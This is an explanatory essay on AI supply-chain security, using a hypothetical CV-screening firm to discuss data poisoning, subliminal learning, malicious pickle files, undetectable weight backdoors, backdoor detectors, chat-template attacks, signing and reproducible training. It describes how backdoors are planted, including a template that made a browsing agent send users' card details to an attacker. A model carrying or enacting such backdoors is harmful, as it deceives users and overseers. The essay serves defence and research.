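A perceptual hash is more tolerant because it barely changes when someone resizes a picture, and COYO-700M comes with such hashes. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents a way to harden perceptual hashes, though its mathematical guarantee covers the reverse case, where someone alters a banned image so it no longer matches.

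By the time Carlini and colleagues revised their paper, the maintainers of six datasets had begun to publish SHA-256 hashes. The researchers had also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they logged. Past experience suggests that many users won't turn it on. Two older datasets of faces already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

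### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the data, the attack should become impractical as models grow, because larger models are trained on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the most efficient amount.

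The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean text. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This does little harm, but researchers can measure it without further training. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller model sizes and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

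The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200.

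The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares these 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to poison a fixed 0.1% of the training data, the share used in an earlier study.

| Weights | Training tokens | Documents at a fixed 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
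| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 0.00016% |

In the experiment, an attacker needed at most 250 documents to attack either the smallest or the largest model. Under the old assumption, attacking the largest would take 22 times as many documents as attacking the smallest.

A rough calculation suggests why. In practice, the training algorithm takes each step on a small batch of B examples. With n examples in all, one pass through the data takes n/B steps. If m of the examples are poisoned, they make up a share m/n of the average batch. Let g be the push that a poisoned example gives to the weights behind the backdoor, and η the step size. The total push over the whole pass is then

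(n/B) · η · g · (m/n) = η · g · m / B

The size of the dataset, n, cancels out because more clean data dilutes each step but also adds steps. The calculation assumes that clean examples never push these weights back, which is plausible for a trigger that ordinary text doesn't contain. That assumption would fail if an attacker wanted the model to place Paris in Germany, because thousands of clean documents would train it to place Paris in France.

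Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the CV company does. They gave an 8-billion-weight Llama model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The experiments did not include models above 13 billion weights or test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. A backdoor that produces behaviour more complex than gibberish may need more poisoned data. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened that behaviour.

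Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, makes two further points in the defenders' favour. It says attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any particular page into the training data, rather than by the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make that page longer. Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This order helps the defender only if inspection can find the poison.

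### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from training data that may contain nothing for an inspector to find. Zhao and Zhong (2026) describe how it works in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. One copy of a model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald" and then generates lists of whole numbers. A second copy, the student, trains on the lists without ever seeing the instruction. The student then becomes more likely to answer emerald when asked for its favourite colour.

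The instruction slightly changes how often the teacher picks certain numbers, and the student learns the pattern over thousands of lists. The lists contain no hidden message in the usual sense. Starting from the same weights as the teacher helps the student learn the pattern. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a proof that a small enough step of imitation, on any data, can't move such a student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss.

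The idea behind it takes a few lines. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's output, measured by squared error, its weights move by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

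Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. This argument wouldn't hold if the student had started from different weights, because its J would be different.

Subliminal learning is an imprecise way to attack a model. Zhao and Zhong trained student models on the output of teacher models with various favourite cities, animals and colours. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could promote green more than emerald. They note that other researchers have found the effect brittle. Their own students all started from the same model as their teachers, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports a conjecture that transfer between different models fails.

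Within those limits, filters have done little to stop it. In *A balloon effect* (2026), researchers evened out a visible statistic in the teacher's numbers and found no detectable reduction in what the student learned. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that preferred destructive commands. A keyword filter cleaned their records, and an AI auditor then found only one more to remove out of 1,200, but the students still acquired the preference. Students did not inherit a preference that the teacher showed only after a trigger phrase. So far, this result is evidence against backdoors spreading by this route, but it doesn't rule them out, because that teacher had learned its behaviour from fewer examples.

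This matters to anyone who trains a model on text that another model wrote. If the CV company had a copy of its base model write practice CVs, a reviewer could read and approve every one. But the company would learn more from a record of which model wrote them, and under what instructions, than from the text itself.

### Review, signatures, permissions and scans

Code review works partly because a change to a program is usually short. Looking at five billion images for one second each would take one person about 158 years without a break. About 700 people working eight-hour days could do it in a year, which a large company could afford, but a second is hardly enough to judge a picture and its caption. Spot checks are cheaper but less likely to catch poisoned data. If the clean documents for Souly and colleagues' largest model were as long as the poisoned ones, there were about 155 million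 of them. A reviewer who read 100,000 documents at random would have had about a 15% chance of coming across any of the 250 poisoned ones. The CV company could have someone read all 50,000 of its applications, but an invented society looks much like a real but obscure one.

Signing works for a complete dataset much as it does for a program. A signature on a list of image links covers only the links, so Carlini and colleagues want a hash for each image. Nobody checked the pages in a crawl of the open web, so a signature on the crawl shows only that the data matches the crawler's copy.

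Least privilege is hard to apply to a web crawl, because everyone with a website is a contributor, and to the CV company's data, because every applicant is one too. Access control still helps after collection. Applicants write their CVs, but the company decides which ones to label "hired". If few employees can edit the labels, an outsider who wants to plant a false association has to get people hired or win over an insider. This makes the attack on the company harder, though Carlini and colleagues' buyers succeeded without controlling the captions.

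A scanner can search a dataset for malicious code, like that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but poisoned examples can consist of ordinary text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on a dataset that was about 2% poisoned. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive data filtering. Its tests included defenders who knew exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted.

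False alarms matter less in filtering training data than in most security work. A developer who discards 1% of 155 million documents still has plenty to train on, so a filter can remove many clean documents without doing much harm. But it has to catch nearly all the poisoned ones, since an attacker can supply more than 250 to make up for those it removes.

### The illegal images in LAION-5B

The best-known failure of a web-scale dataset involved no attacker. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) recounts that researchers built LAION-5B by extracting 5.86 billion image links and their captions from pages that the non-profit Common Crawl had archived. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on a subset. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material.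 According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the image generators derived from the dataset.

LAION withdrew the dataset that month and released a cleaned version in August 2024, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). With help from child-protection organisations, it compared its links and images with over 16 million hashes of known illegal content and removed 2,236 links, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). A conventional scan worked here because specialists had already identified and listed these images. It could find only images on that list, and there is no comparable list of poisoned examples.

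If LAION had published hashes for every image from the start, they would not have prevented any of this. Nobody had swapped the illegal pictures, so they would have passed the check like the rest. The dataset lacked provenance. For each item it recorded an address and a caption, which reveal little about who made the picture or whether the people in it had agreed to its use. When someone found their own medical records in the dataset, a member of the LAION team replied that the hosting website was responsible.

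*LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, even presents the links as a safeguard. People who want a picture removed can ask the host to delete it, which automatically removes it from the dataset, at least for future downloads. The same reliance on links lets an attacker replace an image. A curator who kept a permanent archive to make hash checks easier would have to handle removal requests directly.

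### What curated sources and good records can do

Defenders of ordinary security practice can reply that these examples mostly involve careless collection. An organisation that takes data from known sources, limits who can change them and checks hashes avoids split-view poisoning and most tampering in storage. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, sets out this approach in detail. It recommends using authoritative sources and keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and what happened to them. It also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that engineers check the database's certificate before each training run and abort if the check fails.

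For datasets made of links, the agencies endorse the remedy Carlini and colleagues proposed, asking curators to attach hashes and users to verify them. They offer less for web crawls, which have no trusted original to hash. A developer could accept a captioned image only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them, but this would also discard whatever appears only once. Organisations that can't do the necessary checking should avoid web-crawled data for now. The agencies call filtering out malicious material at that scale a best-effort task and consider it impractical at present to prescribe exact methods.

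They suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model forgets them, provided that the poisoned examples are few. This advice looks weaker than it did in May 2025, because five months later Souly and colleagues found that mixing extra clean data with the poison made little difference. Training on clean data after the poison helped, but slowly.

Good records are useful even when nobody can recognise poisoned data. If the CV company discovers that one labeller planted false cases, a signed history lets it find every entry that person added or changed, including those that look normal, then remove them and retrain. Without the history, it would have to guess which of the 50,000 applications to trust.

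There is little evidence of how often anyone poisons data outside the laboratory. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one match, a speculator who returned advertisements, and knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The 2022 survey of 139 practitioners contained two reports of poisoning. These results are reassuring about one cheap and visible method, but less so about poison that arrives through the normal channel with an accurate record of its origin.

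The CV company can apply most of the agencies' advice to its own applications, but not to the training data of the open-weight model it downloaded, because it has never seen that data. The agencies recommend that such a company ask the model's developer to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer could certify this in good faith and still pass on a model with a backdoor in its weights.

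## Is a model file code, data or something else?

The folder the CV company downloaded holds 16 gigabytes of weights and a few small text files. Security teams usually review code and restrict what may run, while for data they mostly make sure that nobody has altered or copied it. A model's folder contains both code and data, and the weights don't fit well into either category.

Cesarano and Monperrus use the term "symbolic artefacts" for files that people can understand by reading, including prompt templates, and "trained artefacts" for the weights and any fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of them. A hash can show that two copies of the weights are identical, but not what they will do.

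### Files that run code on loading

Most developers build models in Python, and for years they saved them with pickle, Python's standard method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored object, and the program that loads the file carries them out. Because Python objects can be of any type, including types that developers define themselves, the instructions have to be able to call functions by name. In a model file, that function would normally create an array and fill it with weights. But the instructions can also call the function that passes commands to the operating system. Such a command runs during loading, with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, before anyone uses the model.

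In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face contained malicious code that would run on any machine loading them, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount. If an engineer at the CV company had loaded one of these models on the training machine, the attacker could have reached the applications, the weights and any passwords stored there.

The most thorough remedy is a format that can't express commands. A file in the safetensors format starts with a list of each array's name, dimensions and position, and the rest is numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and doesn't need to call any function named in the file. PyTorch, a leading library for training models, still reads pickle files, but since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default rejected those that refer to anything outside a short list of approved types.

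GGUF, another format that doesn't use pickle, gives some idea of how far the remedy has spread. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. The format accounted for about 89.5% of quantised models there (models whose weights have been rounded to save memory). That percentage doesn't cover full-precision models, and a company that accepts older files can still receive a pickle.

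This case strongly supports the view that AI security is software security. The attack is ordinary malware, and the remedy would work equally well for files unrelated to machine learning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise treats traditional security practice and malware scanning as the first line of defence against tampered code in model files. Changing the format is better than scanning because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

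### A backdoor made of numbers

Suppose the company now accepts only safetensors files. Nothing in them can run, but the publisher may still have given the model a backdoor. A simplified example shows why a malware scanner wouldn't notice. Take a harmless model f and add one term:

f′(x) = f(x) + c · max(0, w·x − t)

Here w is a set of weights that responds to the trigger, t is a threshold, and c sets the size of the effect. For an ordinary CV, w·x stays below t, so the extra term is zero and both models give the same score. When a CV contains the trigger, the term becomes positive and the score jumps.

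The backdoor consists of w, t and c, which are numbers among billions of others. A list of known patterns wouldn't help detect it, because another training run could produce a different w with the same effect. In a real model, the effect may also be spread over many weights.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models, no practical test can find the backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays another firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key, with which it can alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test D can tell the backdoored model h̃ from an honestly trained model h:

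|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≈ 0

D = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor. Any remaining difference has to be too small to be of practical use. What they could prove depends on how much the defender can see:

| What the defender can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Models trained on random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
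| All the weights and the training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard |

These assumptions are reasonable. Much of modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Lattice problems underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when only a few of the variables are involved.

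The result for "any classifier" could apply to a large model like the CV screener, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who reads the weights. That reader might notice the added part, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it without the key. The two results for defenders who see everything cover much simpler models, whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Language models are trained extensively after their starting values are set, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive that training. They describe this part of their work as a proof of concept. They conclude overall that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but they haven't proved this for a language model whose weights the defender can read.

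They also show that further training may not remove a backdoor. An attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the method of small steps used in training, leaves it unchanged. If the attacker did this to the whole base model, the company's engineers would notice that fine-tuning had no effect. Protecting only the part containing the backdoor would be harder to notice.

Defenders are in a better position if the attacker can only poison the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers the rule V that determines which inputs count as triggers. If training on m labeled examples makes a model follow V with few errors, a defender with m labeled examples can run the same training procedure and learn V equally well. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't train the model to follow it either. Kaneko tested this on four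 language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both attacker and defender succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Defenders who suspect a backdoor will have trouble getting the labeled examples, because they usually have no inputs that activate it. Kaneko's proof is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that one exists, and it assumes that the attacker can influence the model only through the labels in the training data. This is roughly true of the labeller with a grudge at the CV company, but not of the publisher of the base model, who could set every weight directly.

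### What backdoor detectors have found

The detectors published in 2026 look for traces that backdoors tend to leave. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner in full. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. When prompted with the formatting marks from its chat template, a backdoored model often repeats pieces of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests short strings from this text. A string is suspicious if the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, or if adding it makes the answer nearly fixed. The search is easier because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

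*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. Other researchers monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of this monitoring approach and of Microsoft's scanner.

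| Method | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed response to the trigger | 41 poisoned and 13 clean models | Detected 36 of 41 (87.8%), with no false alarms |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code after the trigger | 6 poisoned models | Reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all |
| Ranking tokens from the weights alone | 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | Ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 |
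| Monitoring internal activity | Models given backdoors for research | Area under the curve (AUROC) above 99% |

The last figure means that the monitor scores a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case more than 99% of the time. It can warn of misbehaviour as it begins, but someone has to keep the monitor running.

These results weaken the claim that people can't learn anything about a model's behaviour by reading its weights. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% rate would mean about 1,800 false alarms if Hugging Face scanned one clean model from each of its 180,000 GGUF repositories. The scanner's tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, a range that includes the CV company's model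 but not the largest models.

The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves, often with a fixed phrase as the trigger. An attacker could use a meaning as the trigger instead, such as a certain kind of career history, which applicants can express in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, assuming that the defender already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) can get close to the trigger. For a backdoor that responded to a request placed between lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it suggested role-play as an archaic character. Its suggested prompts didn't activate the backdoor, but they gave an investigator a useful lead.

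Attackers may also adapt to a detector they know about. In eight models trained with a penalty designed to hide the trigger from the ranking method, the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking, but in each model it still came first in at least one of the places examined. Other attackers may avoid poisoned training data by editing weights directly, as *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes. AI auditors able to inspect and run a model, but without a clean copy for comparison, could identify such edits. The edited models were all variants of three base models, so the auditors may do less well on others.

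For the CV company, a backdoor scan is worth running on the base model. A positive result would be a good reason to choose another model, but a negative one would make a backdoor only somewhat less likely. Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside other defences.

### Text files that change what a model does

The folder's smaller files can change the model's behaviour without any change to the weights. The chat template, for example, is a short program, usually written in Jinja2, that lays out instructions and user text every time someone uses the model. A GGUF file stores the template together with the weights.

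Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of eighteen models from seven families. When the user's question contained the phrase "please answer precisely", the template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, the altered template produced the same prompt as the original, and accuracy hardly changed. In another test, a web-browsing agent with an altered template sent the user's payment card details to the researchers' server in all four trials where the trigger was present, and the purchase still went through normally.

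Hugging Face's automated scans didn't flag the altered models that the researchers uploaded and later removed. The scans look for problems such as malware and unsafe loading, but the models' templates only checked for certain text and inserted more, as legitimate templates do. A flaw disclosed in 2024 had let templates run commands on the host computer. Restricting what a template may execute fixes that flaw, but a restricted template can still give the model bad instructions. Defences against prompt injection failed unless they also made the agent useless, because the model received the hidden text as a system instruction, with more authority than anything the user wrote.

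*BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of attack on classification tasks, which are close to what the CV screener does. A template that checked for the name of an invented professional society could raise an applicant's score, as the 250 poisoned applications did, but without any training.

Unlike poisoned weights, an altered template is easy to review. The attack adds fewer than ten lines of readable code, and an engineer can compare the template with the version in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues worry that this comparison would raise too many false alarms at scale, because many organisations change templates for good reasons. The problem seems manageable, though, because they found only 3,130 distinct templates in the 1.8 million GGUF files. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about thirteen working weeks and would then need to review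 only new ones. An attacker could encode the trigger to hide it, but a reviewer would have reason to question a template that decodes hidden text.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines the scripts around a model. One script, called a wrapper, builds the prompt and formats the answer, using values from a settings file. In the paper's attack, the wrapper alters the answer only if a hidden marker in its code and certain values in the settings file both pass a check. Someone who inspects either file separately may see nothing wrong. On the paper's five main models, the attack altered the answer in 91% to 100% of cases without defences and in 68% to 82% with them.

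The attack is less novel than its name suggests. The wrapper changes the answer after the model produces it, so the model has no part in the attack. Someone also has to supply a secret key on the victim's machine, which an outside attacker may be unable to arrange. The researchers used harmless alterations, such as added banners and disclaimers. Their results mainly show that companies should review and protect these files as code, even if they look like packaging.

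### What a signature on a model establishes

As with other software, a valid signature on a model shows only who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models. The tool hashes the files in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. It can use Sigstore, a service that links signatures to the signers' accounts and records them in a public log.

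*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing a model with about 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, the CV company's model would take a minute or two, which is fine for a download but annoying if engineers check the model every time they load it. The Sentry system does the hashing on the graphics processor that runs the model, and was up to 269 times faster than the ordinary method in the paper's tests. This makes it practical to check the model at every load and catch a file that someone altered on the company's own storage after the first check.

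Gan and Ghodsi assume that the model's provider is secure. Their system protects against tampering in transit, on the hub or in the user's storage, but if the provider trained a backdoor into the weights, the signature would still be valid. They mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. Frequent checks could reveal that an insider had replaced a signed file, but not that the insider had sabotaged the model before a colleague signed it.

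The choice of which files to sign also matters. Arif and colleagues' attack still worked when only the weights, containers or packages had signatures. They say that signing the full bundle, including the wrapper and settings, blocks the attack by construction. This is true if the user requires the original developer's signature. An attacker who publishes an altered model can also sign the full bundle, and the signature will correctly identify the attacker as the publisher.

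Many users also don't run the file that the developer released. Fogel and colleagues explain that developers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into the quantised GGUF files that people actually use. Quantising rounds the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches the file. Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting a model between formats, unlike training one, typically gives identical output from identical input. The CV company could therefore download the signed original and do the conversion itself, instead of trusting a stranger's copy. The signature still wouldn't prove how the developer trained the model, because that would require attestation of the training run.

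### Copying a model through queries

Encryption and access control can stop an intruder from copying the weights. But the owner has to let people use the model, and every answer reveals something about it. In a very simple model, the answers reveal everything. Suppose a model scores applicants on d features:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Someone who can choose the features can recover the whole model in d + 1 queries. They first set every feature to zero, which gives a score of b. They then set one feature at a time to 1, leaving the rest at zero, and each score is b plus that feature's weight. With 20 features, this takes 21 queries.

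No comparably simple method recovers all the weights of a large language model, but an imitator doesn't need them. They can collect questions xᵢ and the model's answers f(xᵢ; θ), then train a model g of their own to give similar answers:

L(φ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ; φ), f(xᵢ; θ))

Distillation trains a new model using the same average loss as ordinary training, but with the original model's answers in place of the correct ones. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A competitor can use it to copy what a model does without access to the model file.

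In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on their outputs. OpenAI's terms of use forbid this. OpenAI didn't publish the evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge how much DeepSeek had gained from distillation. If the accusation is correct, the copying needed no break-in, because the queries came from accounts that were allowed to send them, and an access control system would have recorded them as ordinary customer use.

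Owners can limit how much each user learns. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, while the CV screener's 16 gigabytes of weights contain 128 billion bits. Ten thousand applicants who compared their results would learn far too little to reconstruct the weights, though they might still discover which phrases help. If the company sold the screener as a service and returned detailed scores with reasons, customers could learn much more from each query. Query limits would slow an imitator, but they would also affect large employers with many genuine applications.

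Queries can also reveal training data. Microsoft's scanner relies on models repeating what they have memorised, and *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* builds on earlier work that used simple prompts to extract training data from language models. The CV company fine-tuned its model on ten years of real applications. If it let customers chat freely with that model, some might get it to repeat an applicant's personal details, even if the weights were encrypted on disk. If the company returned only a score, this would be much harder.

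## Can a training run be verified like a software build?

A valid signature on the CV company's base model doesn't show that the weights came from the data and scripts the publisher describes. Ordinary software has a similar problem, because users can't tell by looking at a compiled program whether it came from the published source code. Developers deal with this by repeating the build and comparing the results, or by keeping a signed record of each step.

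### How a reproducible build exposes tampering

Suppose an attacker breaks into the machine that compiles a popular program and makes it add a password stealer to everything it builds. The source code is still clean and the project's signature is valid, so neither code review nor a signature check finds anything. A reproducible build would expose the attack in these steps:

1. The project publishes the source code, along with the exact compiler, libraries and settings it used.
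2. It builds the program on its own machine and publishes the hash of the result.
3. Other people build the same source with the same tools, on machines that the attacker doesn't control.
4. They compare hashes. Theirs all agree with one another but differ from the project's.
5. Someone compares the two programs and finds the added code.

Comparing hashes works only because untampered builds of the same source always match. If they sometimes differed by accident, nobody could tell an accident from an attack. The check also misses malicious code hidden in the source itself, because every machine builds the same malicious program and the hashes match.

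Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible either. Build tools often write the current time or the name of a folder into the program, which changes the hash without doing any harm. Developers have to find and remove such differences one at a time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that the Linux distributions Debian, Tails and NixOS have put substantial effort into this.

A signed record is useful when nobody can repeat the build. Gan and Ghodsi describe one common format, in-toto, in which a signed envelope wraps a statement that lists the files it covers and a hash for each. The statement might contain the claim that a certain build service used version 2.1 of the source and a certain compiler to produce a file with a given hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds levels of increasing assurance, so a buyer can ask for a program built to a certain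 level. An engineer can follow the records from the finished program back to the source and reject a program if a record is missing.

These records are only as reliable as the system that signs them. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised build system can insert malicious code and still issue valid signatures, as happened with LiteLLM.

The CV company could keep such records for its own training. It could make a statement that a given script trained a given base model on 50,000 applications and produced a given set of weights. To check the statement independently, someone would have to repeat the training and get the same weights.

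### Why a second run gives different weights

Computers store most of the numbers in training with limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, or slightly more than seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, the numbers that this format can express are 8 apart, so the nearest neighbours of 100,000,000 are 99,999,992 and 100,000,008. The computer rounds anything in between. As a result, the order of an addition can change the answer:

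(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second calculation, the sum in brackets should be −99,999,999. The format cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

Training involves an enormous number of such additions, because the algorithm sums many small contributions to compute each gradient, which it uses to adjust the weights. A graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many units that run at the same time. In the fastest method, each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The units can finish in a different order from run to run, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

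*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by repeating the same gradient calculation ten times on the same inputs. With the fastest method, the largest deviation averaged 0.00024 in one setting and 0.00049 in another. Fixing the order of addition reduced the deviation to zero.

If rounding raises the gradient for one weight by δ, an update with step size η moves that weight by an extra η · δ. If η is 0.0001 and δ is 0.0005, the difference is 0.00000005. That hardly matters by itself, but the next step calculates its gradients from slightly different weights and adds rounding differences of its own. After thousands of steps, two runs that nobody tampered with have produced different files, so their hashes don't match.

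The models may also behave differently. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which runs that differed only by effects this small produced meaningfully different models. A retrained model can get cases wrong that it used to get right. At the CV company, models from two runs that nobody tampered with might send different borderline applicants to a recruiter.

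Other sources of variation are easier to control. Training uses random numbers to choose the starting weights and shuffle the examples. An engineer can reproduce these numbers by saving the seed, the number from which the computer generates them. Some software also tries several versions of a calculation on the machine it is running on and keeps the fastest. Yang and colleagues explain that these versions do the same mathematics but don't necessarily produce the same bits. An engineer therefore has to fix the version as well as the seed.

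### The four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that established ways of protecting the software supply chain leave four gaps when applied to AI. They name each gap after a property they think AI systems lack.

A model is verifiable if a recipient can independently confirm that it is what its producer claims. In one example, an attacker takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The cluster signs the usual records, so they appear valid. Investigators who repeat the training on clean machines get a different hash, but this would happen even without an attack, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model was tampered with.

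Versioning lets an operator record a working combination of components and return to it later. Many AI systems search documents using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. If an operator updates the embedding model but keeps the old search index, the new model's numbers can't be meaningfully compared with those in the index. The system still returns documents, but worse ones, and no package manager warns that the two components are incompatible. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the operator may be unable to return to the earlier version.

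Observability means that operators can detect a change in behaviour and trace it to a cause. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a question-answering system whose answers get worse over two weeks, during which one team rebuilds the search index, another tightens an output filter and a third edits the model's instructions. The dashboards show normal speed and error rates, so nobody can tell which change was responsible. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend labelling every answer with the versions of all the components that produced it.

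Traceability means being able to list everything a model came from and everything derived from it. After investigators found illegal images in LAION-5B, they recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to those models.

Much of the work to close the versioning and observability gaps would adapt existing software practice. Package managers already use lockfiles, which list the exact version of every library in a program, and Cesarano and Monperrus want something similar for models, indexes and prompts. Labelling answers with versions would also be a familiar kind of logging. Verifiability is harder, because it depends on whether anyone can repeat or otherwise check the training.

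Cesarano and Monperrus seem to overstate the limits of current traceability tools. They write that in-toto and SLSA represent only deterministic steps with a single parent, whereas a model may descend from several datasets and other models. But *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes in-toto statements that cover datasets, scripts, libraries and settings together, so the format can apparently record several inputs. Getting companies to fill in the statements may be harder. Cesarano and Monperrus acknowledge that suppliers may withhold this information to protect trade secrets, comply with data licences or avoid liability.

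### What the 392 million lines contain

The four gaps concern models and data, but most of the supply chain that Cesarano and Monperrus measured is ordinary code. They began with the roles an AI system needs to fill, such as storing data, coordinating training and serving answers, and used a language model to help list open-source candidates for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, confirmed that someone used it in production, and made sure every role had at least one project. This left 48 projects.

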